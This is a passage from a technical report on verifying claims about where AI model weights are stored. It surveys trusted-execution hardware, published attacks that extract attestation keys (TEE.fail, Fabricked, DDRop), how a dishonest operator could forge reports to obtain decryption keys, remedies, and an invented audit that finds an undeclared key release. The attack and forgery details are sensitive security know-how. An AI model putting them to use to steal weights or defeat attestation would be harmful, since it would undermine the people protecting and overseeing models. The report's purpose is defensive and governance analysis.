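Gloria Z thinks the hardest assumption to accept is about where the signing keys come from. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate these keys and build them into their chips. Anyone who has a key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports without owning the chip.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a customer using that product must trust AMD to have put no backdoor in the silicon, to keep its root keys safe, to write security firmware without exploitable flaws and to distribute authentic certificates. In return, the customer no longer has to trust the rest of the cloud provider's software and staff. This is a good exchange for a company that rents servers, since AMD has little to gain from stealing its model. It may be a worse one for a treaty partner if the rival state could pressure the chip maker.

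The verifier also has to trust the factory that made the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Under their draft SL5 standard, organisations test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware, and inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These tests are good at finding counterfeits and missing features, but they would probably miss a backdoor that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal. Outsiders can examine open chip designs such as Caliptra, but Gloria Z notes that fabrication remains opaque.

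#### Firmware

Firmware implements most of the other protections, so altered accelerator firmware could switch off memory isolation and attestation together. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained several firmware flaws in the first generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret from which the chips derive their signing keys. With that secret, the researchers could forge attestation reports for those processors.

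*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies under which independent verification requires open-source firmware. If the firmware is closed, a matching hash shows only that the machine runs the firmware its maker shipped.

#### Measured software and reference values

The hardware will measure and sign an image even if it contains a backdoor, and the measurement can be incomplete. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI and found that settings outside the measurement were an important source of weaknesses. For weights, the crash-dump settings mentioned earlier are an obvious example.

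*Kettle* (2026) proposes building the software inside a TEE, so that a signed report shows which source code version and packages went into it. This is useful when a build is not reproducible. But the proof of what went into the software then depends on the same hardware as the proof that it is running, so someone who can forge one report can forge the other.

#### Key administrators and verifiers

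In NVIDIA's reference architecture, a single key-release authority owns the reference values, the release policy and the audit of releases. A corrupt administrator at that authority could approve a bad image, release the key to it and alter the audit record to hide this. The SL5 draft requires two people for sensitive operations on keys and weights, preferably enforced by splitting a secret between them. This protects against one corrupt employee, but an operator who employs both people could still have them act together.

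A verifier may lack independence from the chip maker as well as from the operator. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that treats the owner of the hardware as untrusted but relies on an Intel service to check Intel's own reports. A verifier can avoid using that service by checking the signatures itself, but it still depends on Intel's keys.

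Attackers can also target the verifier, so *TrustMee* (2026) treats both incoming evidence and the code that checks each vendor's format as potentially hostile, and runs that code in a sandbox. It also assumes that nobody can make a TEE sign a false statement, an assumption researchers have disproved for several products.

### Attacks published since 2024

#### Attacks through software

Some of these attacks require only control of the host's software, which TEEs are meant to resist. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights, and a weakness Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the lowest layer of code in the chip. The weakness could allow malicious microcode to load.

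In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that it let someone with administrator rights on the host run code inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released microcode updates in July and October 2025. Fixes for some embedded processors were due in April 2026.

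Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, is more serious for storage claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports without physical access to the machine. The attack worked every time. The researchers confirmed it on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD also listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, so for about eight months a dishonest host could have forged reports that verifiers had no public reason to doubt.

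#### Attacks with physical access

The four attacks below require access to the hardware. The costs of WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025), and the cost of DDRop comes from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Secrets, including attestation keys | Intel: outside the threat model |
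| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Mainly the ability to tamper with protected memory | Intel: outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, in some cases attestation keys | Neither vendor planned a fix |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200, plus control of the host's software | On TDX, full control of virtual machines and forged reports, with more limited effects on AMD | Both vendors: outside the threat model |

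TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for AI. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), some of the attestation keys they extracted came from fully updated machines that verifiers would have trusted. With those keys they could also defeat NVIDIA's protection for accelerators and run AI workloads outside any TEE. TEE.fail even extracted keys from newer AMD processors with a feature that can hide encrypted memory from the host's software.

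Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and says the result doesn't change Intel's position on physical attacks. Responding to the two earlier attacks, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a flaw. SC Media reported that AMD planned no mitigation for TEE.fail.

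AMD has responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack. Asad and colleagues explain that current firmware runs an extra memory check when the machine starts and reports its completion in the attestation, so a verifier can refuse machines that have not run the check. SC Media reports that DDRop has no such simple fix because the weakness is in the hardware. The processors' memory encryption does not guarantee freshness.

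Getting to the machine may be the hardest part of a physical attack for a thief, but a dishonest operator already has access to it. The prices in the table are also too low to deter anyone who wanted a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

### A forged report looks genuine

Suppose an operator has extracted the signing key of one of its servers. The operator can use it to sign a forged report that contains an approved measurement, the key broker's latest nonce and a public key created on an ordinary computer. The signature is valid and the certificates lead to the chip maker's root, so the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key to the operator's public key and logs a normal release. The operator can then decrypt the weights anywhere.

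The release policy also requires reports from two accelerators, but the TEE.fail results suggest that this would not reliably protect it. The broker also cannot find the problem by examining the report more closely, as Help Net Security noted about the Weight Custody Manifest.

The policy names four specific processors, which is one useful defence. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the maker's certificate ties each signing key to a specific chip. A thief who buys a used server and extracts its key can therefore forge reports only for that server, whose processor is not on the list. If the policy accepted any genuine Intel or AMD processor, a key extracted from any one of them could open the weights. The list doesn't protect against the operator, who owns all four processors.

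Naming the machine also addresses a related weakness in attested connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection and found none that prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. In this attack, the client checks a sound server but encrypts its data to the compromised one. Affected systems include the one WhatsApp uses for private AI processing. Sakurai argues that checking who manages the machine can also reduce this risk.

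If the operator extracts a signing key, the verifier has reason to doubt old evidence too. The operator could sign a report today with last year's nonce and place it in the archive. The verifier could detect the backdating only by comparing that report with a copy of the original that an outsider received last year.

### What the vendors exclude

NVIDIA is fairly open about the limits of its architecture. It aims to stop a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, an attacker from copying readable weights off a disk and anyone from attaching standard debugging tools. It does not claim to protect against:

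- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference software inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs the data it handles
- a compromised attestation or key-release administrator
- side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing
- physical attack

The platform operator can also switch the machine off, which is a problem for customers but does not make a storage claim false.

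Most of these exclusions are tolerable when the model provider and the platform operator are separate companies. The provider does not want to leak its own weights, so it will write the image carefully. When one company is both provider and operator and an outsider is checking it, that company controls the image, the inference software, the administrators and the building. All but one of the exclusions then describe something the company could do deliberately. The exception is side channels, which are still easier to exploit for whoever runs the host.

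Asad and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AMD. The company that hosts the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, and the threat model assumes that it may attack through the hypervisor but will not attack the silicon. That assumption makes sense for a large cloud provider with a few untrustworthy administrators. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report contains no evidence that anyone prevents physical attacks at the site, so the report gives a dishonest operator no reason to refrain from them.

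Thiergart and colleagues apply a stricter standard and find that current accelerators fall short. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's TEE rather than on the accelerator itself. A compromised Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose weights in an accelerator that has no flaw. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Both are serious gaps at SL5, where the opponent may have a budget of up to $1 billion and years to carry out an attack.

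### Remedies

The physical attacks would be much less effective if processors encrypted memory differently, a change SecurityWeek lists among the WireTap researchers' proposals. But Sakurai says it requires changes to the processor's hardware, and that an older Intel design that resisted such attacks disappeared partly because it was slow. For now, operators have to rely on other remedies.

#### Revocation

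Revocation works well for flaws that the maker can repair. After Fabricked, a verifier could reject any firmware older than the fix. It should also recheck results it accepted from the old firmware, since some may have been false.

It works badly for keys extracted physically. The TEE.fail machines were already up to date, so there was no newer version to demand. The maker could revoke a single chip, but somebody must first report that its key has leaked, and a dishonest operator will not. Revoking a whole generation of processors would work, but it would also shut out every honest operator that uses them.

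Sakurai's proposal adds a second kind of revocation. An organisation issues its own certificate for each processor it manages, using an identifier unique to the chip, and can withdraw that certificate without waiting for the maker. This is useful when the organisation sells a server or suspects that someone has tampered with one.

#### Guarded and inspected sites

A physical attack requires access to the machine. The SL5 draft would put the weights in windowless rooms with interlocking doors and require guards to answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the room stores its contents. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that its device takes only minutes to install. An attacker may therefore finish before the guards arrive, even if they arrive on time, so the operator should inspect the servers after an unexplained alarm before using them again.

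A remote verifier also needs evidence that a particular machine is in such a place, and Sakurai's certificates provide some. The verifier checks the normal attestation report, then confirms that the organisation's certificate names the same chip. In tests this added about 5 milliseconds. The method covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm version ran only in an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. AMD and Intel have comparable features, but AMD's is meant for cloud providers and Intel's works only with Intel's own technology.

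Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate therefore protects well against a thief who passes off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre, but not against the organisation itself, which would be vouching for its own behaviour.

An outside inspector could issue the certificates instead, after testing and sealing the four servers in building B. The operator could have extracted the keys before the visit, however. Some Intel processors have a reset that replaces the secrets their reports rely on, so the inspector could insist on watching this reset before issuing a certificate.

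The verifier also has to trust whoever approved the site. The SL5 draft lets an organisation's chief security officer or site manager approve the organisation's own secure rooms, and lists how much assurance this gives as an open question. A regulator should therefore ask for approval from someone outside the organisation.

#### Tamper-responding enclosures

An enclosure can be built to detect attempts to open it and erase the secrets inside. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles readable data, including its compute cores and memory, because protecting only the chip that stores the keys would leave the weights exposed. Accelerator makers would have to include this protection in their designs years before the chips go on sale. The proposed guarantee processor described earlier, flexHEG, depends on such an enclosure.

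A simpler enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this is the right standard for governance, because the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly verifies nuclear agreements without tamper-proof equipment. Such an enclosure suits a verifier who wants to catch a dishonest operator, because a broken seal is reason to reject every report from that machine since the last inspection. It is less useful to an operator worried about theft, since the weights may be gone by the time anyone notices the broken seal.

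Both kinds of enclosure are weaker against an operator who can buy a hundred and practise on them. A verifier can make this harder by adding its own seals, with features the operator has not seen, and by visiting at unpredictable times. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms found that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature.

#### Accelerators that do not rely on the processor

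Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control access to their own memory, whatever the host or its processor does. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a promising example. Its users don't have to trust the host's processor. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware attests the sequence of tasks it runs. This attestation is aimed at thieves who combine several permitted operations to extract data.

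With such an accelerator, the weights could stay encrypted until they were inside the chip, and a key extracted from the server's processor would not decrypt them. That would remove a weakness that currently affects every server with an Intel or AMD processor. The verifier would still have to trust the accelerator's maker, firmware and signing key, and a physical attack on the accelerator could still succeed. The SL5 draft advises organisations to approach chip makers during the design stage, since nobody can add these features to finished chips.

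#### Evidence from several vendors

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over more keys and thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to depend only on chip makers from one country. Adding vendors can make forgery harder or easier, depending on how the verifier combines their evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that someone can forge reports from maker A and an independent 5% chance that someone can forge reports from maker B. If the verifier requires valid evidence from both, a forger must forge both, and the chance of a successful forgery falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the verifier accepts evidence from either, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

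| Rule | Example | Chance of forgery | If one maker revokes its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | A server has to present reports from two makers' components | 0.25% | The model stops |
| Either suffices | The key broker serves both AMD and Intel servers | 9.75% | The model keeps running on the other maker's servers |

Buying both AMD and Intel servers spreads an operator's supply and uptime risks, but it also lets a thief choose whichever processor maker is easier to attack, because each server passes verification based on one maker's report.

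For links between facilities, the SL5 draft requires data to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Rezabek and colleagues' scheme for tying a virtual machine to a data centre also requires two reports, one from the processor and one from a TPM. Sakurai objects that a TPM has security flaws of its own and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report. The delay hardly matters for a check that runs once an hour. A broken TPM would remove the extra assurance about the site but would not weaken the processor's report.

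The figure of 0.25% is too low if the same attack works on both makers' products, as TEE.fail did on Intel's and AMD's. Reports from a processor and a Blackwell accelerator are not independent either, because the accelerator's isolation depends on the processor. Products from two makers in different countries, with different designs, would come closer to independence.

Even then, agreement between reports protects the evidence better than it protects the weights. Two layers of encryption can protect a file in transit or on a drive, because an attacker must remove both. But during inference, each accelerator holds its share of the weights in readable form, so an attacker who can read that chip's memory can copy that share without forging any report.

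## Assembling and judging the evidence for an audit

An auditor judging a storage claim relies mostly on records the operator kept before the audit began. Which records exist depends largely on the rules and standards the operator follows.

### Storage records in rules and standards

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to record where weights are stored. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may also show this in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

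Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". This applies to weights they have not released. They also set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored weights with keys held in a TPM, and regularly inspect their sites for unauthorised people and devices. They use attested TEEs "as appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developer.

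The registry is a record, not a technical proof, and it stays inside the company. Each signatory sends a report on its security measures to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, but the Code does not require the signatory to attach the registry. The AI Office can ask for evidence that a signatory follows the Code, so it could probably ask about the registry. The Code calls for independent security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. If someone steals the weights, the developer must report the theft within five days of learning about it.

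A signatory may replace the registry with another measure that accounts equally well for all copies. It is also exempt from the duty if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, so it could stop keeping the registry for an older model once somebody publishes a better one.

RAND's recommendations have no legal force, although the Code names them as guidance that developers can compare themselves with. At SL1, RAND recommends a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the log goes into a system that accepts new entries but no edits, and an accredited outside firm reviews and tests the organisation's security. SL3 adds central management of weight storage and devices that hold only weights and related security data. At SL4, hardware protects the logs. These recommendations are mostly for records and controls, and an operator could follow them without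 giving an outsider anything to verify except the reviewer's report.

RAND's separate guide to security controls recommends checking weights against hashes and digital signatures. This is a technical test, but the operator performs it itself. The guide also sensibly recommends regular backups, though each one adds a copy that the operator has to list and eventually erase.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and meant to feed into an international standard. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* reports that developers should publish hashes of the model components they share, and that users should be told where their data is stored. The hashes let a recipient confirm that it has the right file, but the location provision covers users' data rather than model weights.

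### Evidence from deployed services

Some AI services already give customers much better evidence than these rules require, but it too is mostly about users' data.

Cohere, a language model developer, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted that runs each customer's model inside TEEs on dedicated machines. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a customer checks these machines before sending a prompt. On AMD servers, a program at the customer's site sends a nonce and checks the processor's report itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the accelerators. On Intel servers, an Intel service does the checking and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. In both cases, the customer's program refuses to connect if the measurements differ from the approved ones. Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases, and customers can rebuild the open-source software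 to confirm them.

Intel also offers proof that its own checking service ran unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel SGX, from which the WireTap researchers extracted attestation keys. The proof is useful against a dishonest employee at the service but weak against someone who can attack the service's hardware.

Cohere's list of measured items includes firmware, the kernel, the inference software and the rules for running it, but not the weights or the server's location. This is reasonable given the service's purpose. Cohere's *Security Model* states the goal as keeping prompts and responses from every other party, including Cohere, and treats the model provider as the party that supplies the weights. A customer can therefore confirm which software reads its prompts, but not which weight file that software loaded or how many other copies Cohere has. Tinfoil comes closer to a storage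 claim because it puts the root hash of the weights into the measured configuration, but the hash identifies only the copy in use.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests too demanding for a user's own device, works similarly. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a log, and the device sends its request only to servers whose attested software appears there. This too protects the user's request but does not account for copies of Apple's models.

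Developers' statements about their own weights are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's 2023 statement that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft included no details that outsiders could test. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes a design but doesn't identify the sites or devices that hold Anthropic's models. The EU Code is unlikely to make such statements much easier to check, because signatories may remove details from their public summaries if publishing them would weaken security.

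### Proposals for international agreements

The proposal to confine weights to a few closely monitored data centres has a fairly modest first step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stay in place. More generally, it suggests that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Most of the other methods it covers would take years of research. One possible exception is a version of flexHEG, the separate security processor, that engineers could perhaps design and test in under two years and fit to existing chips.

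The same work favours limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, with enough outside bandwidth to send text but too little to join a larger training run. The limit is meant to prevent forbidden training, but a low enough one would also slow the theft of weights, as it does in the draft SL5 standard's Weight Enclaves.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence that states could combine:

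- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A full version of any one of these six methods could verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. But the methods are designed to oversee thousands of chips running for months, and the example model needs only two accelerators. A laboratory that ran a hidden copy for ten researchers would not attract the attention that a state would probably attract by serving it to millions of people.

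Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of using a machine's system software to confirm where models and data are located when the operator tries to disguise it. This is close to the central problem in verifying a storage claim. States would also need suitable network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can guard, all of which still have to be built. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods.

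Whistleblower programmes and interviews need far less preparation and are the most direct way to learn of a copy kept in a safe. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. One person can copy 140 GB to a memory stick, whereas hiding a data centre takes hundreds, so even a generous reward might produce no reports.

### An audit of the example model

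This example audit is invented. By the end of 2026 the deployment has grown from four servers to 16. The developer claims that at 09:00 UTC on 1 April 2027 it holds model M only on these servers, ten in building B and six in building D, both in country X. Each server has two accelerators and two 3.84 TB drives. The key brokers follow the release policy described earlier, which now lists 16 processors, and every server renews its lease at 09:00. A regulator appoints an outside auditor to examine the claim and the three months before it.

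#### Records

The auditor requests these records and has the developer sign them before any testing, so that nobody can adjust the inventory to fit the results:

- the serial number, hardware key, rack and building of every server, accelerator and drive
- the ledger of copies since training, including checkpoints, conversions and backups
- the approved software measurements, with the source code or build records behind them
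- every version of the release policy since the key was created
- the complete logs of both key brokers, and the record of who was present when key W-2 was generated
- repair, shipping and disposal records
- a network plan showing every permitted outbound connection

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* is a good starting point for the technical part of this request. It covers firmware versions, image digests, key identifiers and policy versions, and lists the party responsible for each. It omits serial numbers, buildings and copies left over from training because it is meant to document a deployment.

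#### Challenges

The auditor sends a fresh nonce to each of the 16 servers and receives 64 reports, four per server: one each from the processor, the two accelerators and the host's TPM. All have valid signatures, and the processors' reports contain the expected root hash. One accelerator in server 12 runs firmware that is missing from the auditor's list, because the developer had updated the brokers' list in March but sent the auditor an older one. The firmware matches NVIDIA's published reference value, so the auditor accepts the report and notes the error.

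A second test checks that the brokers refuse bad requests. NVIDIA's checklist includes a non-sensitive sample key and model for this kind of test. The developer starts a virtual machine in debug mode, and the machine requests the sample key. Both brokers refuse and log the refusal. If they had released the key, the auditor would have reason to doubt every "released" line in their logs.

The auditor also uses landmarks to time signed replies from each virtual machine. The TPM is too slow to sign these replies because it takes at least 300 milliseconds to produce a report, which gives a distance limit of 45,000 km, more than the circumference of the Earth. The auditor instead uses a key that the virtual machine created at start-up and that the processor's report authenticates. Software can sign with this key in well under a millisecond.

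For the servers in building B, the shortest round trip is 0.6 ms, so they are within 90 km of the landmark. The border is 140 km from the landmark, so the servers are in country X. For building D, the shortest round trip is 1.1 ms, which only shows that the servers are within 165 km. The border is 80 km away, so they could be on either side of it, and the evidence for their location has to come from the inspection.

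#### Spot checks on the drives

The auditor wants to know whether any drive contains readable weights, for example in a forgotten crash dump, but is not allowed to see the weights. The developer can supply a list of hashes, one for each of the 34 million 4 KiB blocks in the weights file. An attested scanning program then hashes each block on a drive and reports only how many match the list. The developer provides similar lists for the 70 GB conversion and the checkpoints.

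The program would find an ordinary copy of the file, such as one left by accident, because file systems normally store files in whole blocks. It would miss a copy that somebody had compressed, encrypted or shifted by a few bytes, as a careful thief might do. It also can't read a drive's spare flash memory.

Scanning 3.84 TB takes about ten minutes at 6.56 GB/s, the speed Sommer and colleagues measured for an unencrypted drive in a confidential virtual machine. The auditor therefore decides to scan all 32 drives, and finds no matches.

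The two buildings also contain 600 other drives, in backup systems and servers for other work. If one of them holds a stray copy, an auditor who scans 60 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to scan 570 for a 95% chance. Sampling works well for checking whether most of a fleet follows a rule. But a single exception makes an exclusivity claim false, so a sample that finds nothing adds little support for it.

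#### Site inspection

Two teams arrive at the same hour on 6 April, one at each building, so the developer cannot move a server between sites and have it counted twice. They find each server by its serial number, disconnect it from the network and challenge it over a direct cable. They then count the drives, trace the network cables and seal the racks. All 16 servers and 32 drives match the signed inventory.

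In building B, the inspectors notice an empty rack slot with two live network cables hanging in it. Staff say the slot is for future expansion. The inspectors photograph it and move on.

#### Reconciling the key releases

The auditor now works out how many key releases there should have been in the 90 days from January to March, without looking at the brokers' logs. The TPMs' restart counts rose by 23 in total, and the measured host software starts the virtual machine exactly once per restart. Repair records show that server 6 was switched off for two of the daily renewals.

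| Source | Key releases |
|---|---|
| Daily renewals by 16 servers for 90 days | 1,440 |
| Renewals missed while server 6 was off | −2 |
| Restarts | +23 |
| Expected total | 1,461 |
| Total in the brokers' logs | 1,462 |

One release is unexplained. Sorting the log by day shows seventeen releases on 11 February, although no server restarted. The extra one went at 15:22 to a processor with hardware key H17, which is not in the inventory. The entry refers to version 21 of the release policy, which adds H17 to the list of approved processors. Version 22, signed three hours later, removes H17. The auditor had received version 21, but the developer's covering note called it a "temporary maintenance update".

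The developer then explains that its engineers had meant to replace an old server. They installed a new one in the empty slot, copied the encrypted weights to its drives and loaded the model. The cooling failed, so they removed the new server and sent it back to the supplier. Nobody added it to the inventory because it had never gone into service.

This explanation fits the cables, the policy versions and a shipping record from 18 February. But the weights were on 17 servers on 11 February, and an encrypted copy left the building a week later. The supplier says it erased the two drives and sold them. Its only evidence is a message from its erasure software that the command completed.

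Because a later leak of W-2 would make that copy readable, the auditor recommends encrypting the weights under a new key, W-3, updating all 16 servers and destroying every copy of W-2. The auditor also examines the archived attestation for H17, which shows approved software with debug mode off. This is fairly good evidence that readable weights never reached the drives.

The reconciliation would have missed a server that used a copy of W-2 kept outside the brokers. The only evidence against such a copy is the record of how the key was generated, which names three people present, all employees.

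#### Verdicts

The auditor calls a claim "shown" if it passed a direct test, assuming the hardware protection and seals are sound. A claim is "supported" if separate pieces of evidence agree but it also depends on a record or judgement the auditor could not test. It is "asserted" if the auditor has only somebody's word for it.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 servers run approved software and load the file with the stated root hash | 64 fresh reports | Shown |
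| That file is model M | Test scores close to those of the public service, from an attested auditing program | Supported |
| The servers' drives hold no readable weights | Scan of all 32 drives, which misses spare flash and disguised copies | Supported |
| The servers were in buildings B and D on 6 April | Direct challenges by inspectors | Shown |
| The servers were there throughout the quarter | Restart counts, repair records and, for building B, timing on one day | Supported |
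| Only 16 servers received the key during the quarter | Seventeenth release on 11 February | False |
| The returned drives no longer hold the ciphertext | The supplier's erasure message | Asserted |
| Nobody has a copy of W-2 outside the brokers and the servers | A record signed by three employees | Asserted |
| No checkpoint survives from training | A ledger that begins on the last day of training | Asserted |

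The result is good for the machines the developer declared but poor for everything else. The developer could improve two of the three "asserted" verdicts with fairly little effort by having an outsider watch the creation of W-3 and the destruction of W-2. The returned drives would then hardly matter. The gap in the evidence about early checkpoints is permanent for this model.

### Protecting the log from later changes

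The seventeenth release was discovered because its entry was still in the log. A system that accepts no edits, as RAND recommends, stops an ordinary employee from removing an entry. But the developer owns that system and could replace it with a new one containing 1,461 entries.

To prevent this, each broker sends the auditor a message every evening with the digest of its newest entry, the number of entries so far and the time. Because the entries are chained by their digests, the developer could not remove the entry for H17 without contradicting the digest sent on the evening of 11 February. The broker should send the message even on days without entries, because otherwise the developer could explain a missing message by saying that nothing had happened.

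A developer could still keep two logs and send digests of one to the regulator and digests of the other to its customers. The recipients can detect this by comparing their digests. A public log, such as the one Cohere uses for its approved measurements, makes the comparison easier.

Larger operators can arrange the entries in a hash tree instead of a chain. With 10,000 servers renewing daily, the log grows by 3.65 million entries a year. A tree lets the operator prove with a few dozen hashes that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, and an outsider can check this without downloading or reading the entries.

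None of this helps if the broker never wrote the entry. The broker's software therefore needs attestation too, and the measured code has to include the policy's rule that the broker writes the entry before sending the key.

### Frequency of checks

Evidence about a server's software goes out of date quickly. Cohere's tokens last only minutes because a customer is about to send private data. For a storage claim, the daily lease renewal already produces a full attestation of every server, so forwarding the results to the auditor takes almost no extra work. A few extra challenges at random times make it harder to change a server between renewals without being detected.

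Inspections are expensive and catch only conditions that last. If an auditor visits on four random days a year and an undeclared server is in the building for ten days, the chance that a visit falls in that period is about 10%. The server in the example stayed for only seven days. Copying the weights takes minutes, so no realistic number of visits would detect the copying as it happens. Visits are mainly useful for confirming that the racks are in their recorded locations and that the seals are intact.

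| Check | Interval | Extra check after |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of every server | Daily, with some random challenges | A firmware fix or revocation |
| Digest of the key-release log | Daily | A change to the release policy |
| Timing from landmarks | Weekly | An unannounced restart |
| Scan of the servers' drives | Monthly | A crash or a drive replacement |
| Reconciliation of releases with the inventory | Monthly | Any refusal for an unknown processor |
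| Site inspection | Twice a year, unannounced | A broken seal or an alarm |

Monthly reconciliation would have exposed the seventeenth release by early March. Signatories to the EU Code check who is authorised to access unreleased weights at least every six months, and generally update their reports on their most capable models as often. That schedule is suitable for a description of security policy but too slow for an inventory of copies.

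### Protecting the operator's secrets

An audit file that lists every building, rack and network connection for a valuable model would be very useful to a thief. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. An operator has good reason to resist an audit that increases the risk of theft, so the auditor should collect as little as possible.

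Most of the tests above don't require access to the weights. The regulator needs even less information than the auditor, so it can receive just the auditor's signed table of verdicts while the detailed records stay in a locked room at the developer's site.

The inventory takes more care because the developer must commit to it in advance without revealing it. For each device, the developer can hash the inventory line together with a long random number and send the auditor only the hash. When the inspectors arrive at a rack, the developer reveals the line and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash to check that it matches. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random number somebody could hash millions of likely ones until one matched. The same method can keep the daily log private until the auditor needs a particular entry.

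The developer will want to supply the laptop that inspectors connect to a server, because a laptop from the auditor could be used to steal data. But the auditor can't trust the developer's laptop either, since it might have been altered to show false responses from the server. One solution is for the auditor to bring two identical laptops. The developer picks one to take apart, and the inspectors use the other, which never leaves the building. The inspectors copy the signed reports onto paper or a write-once disc, which the developer examines before they take it away.
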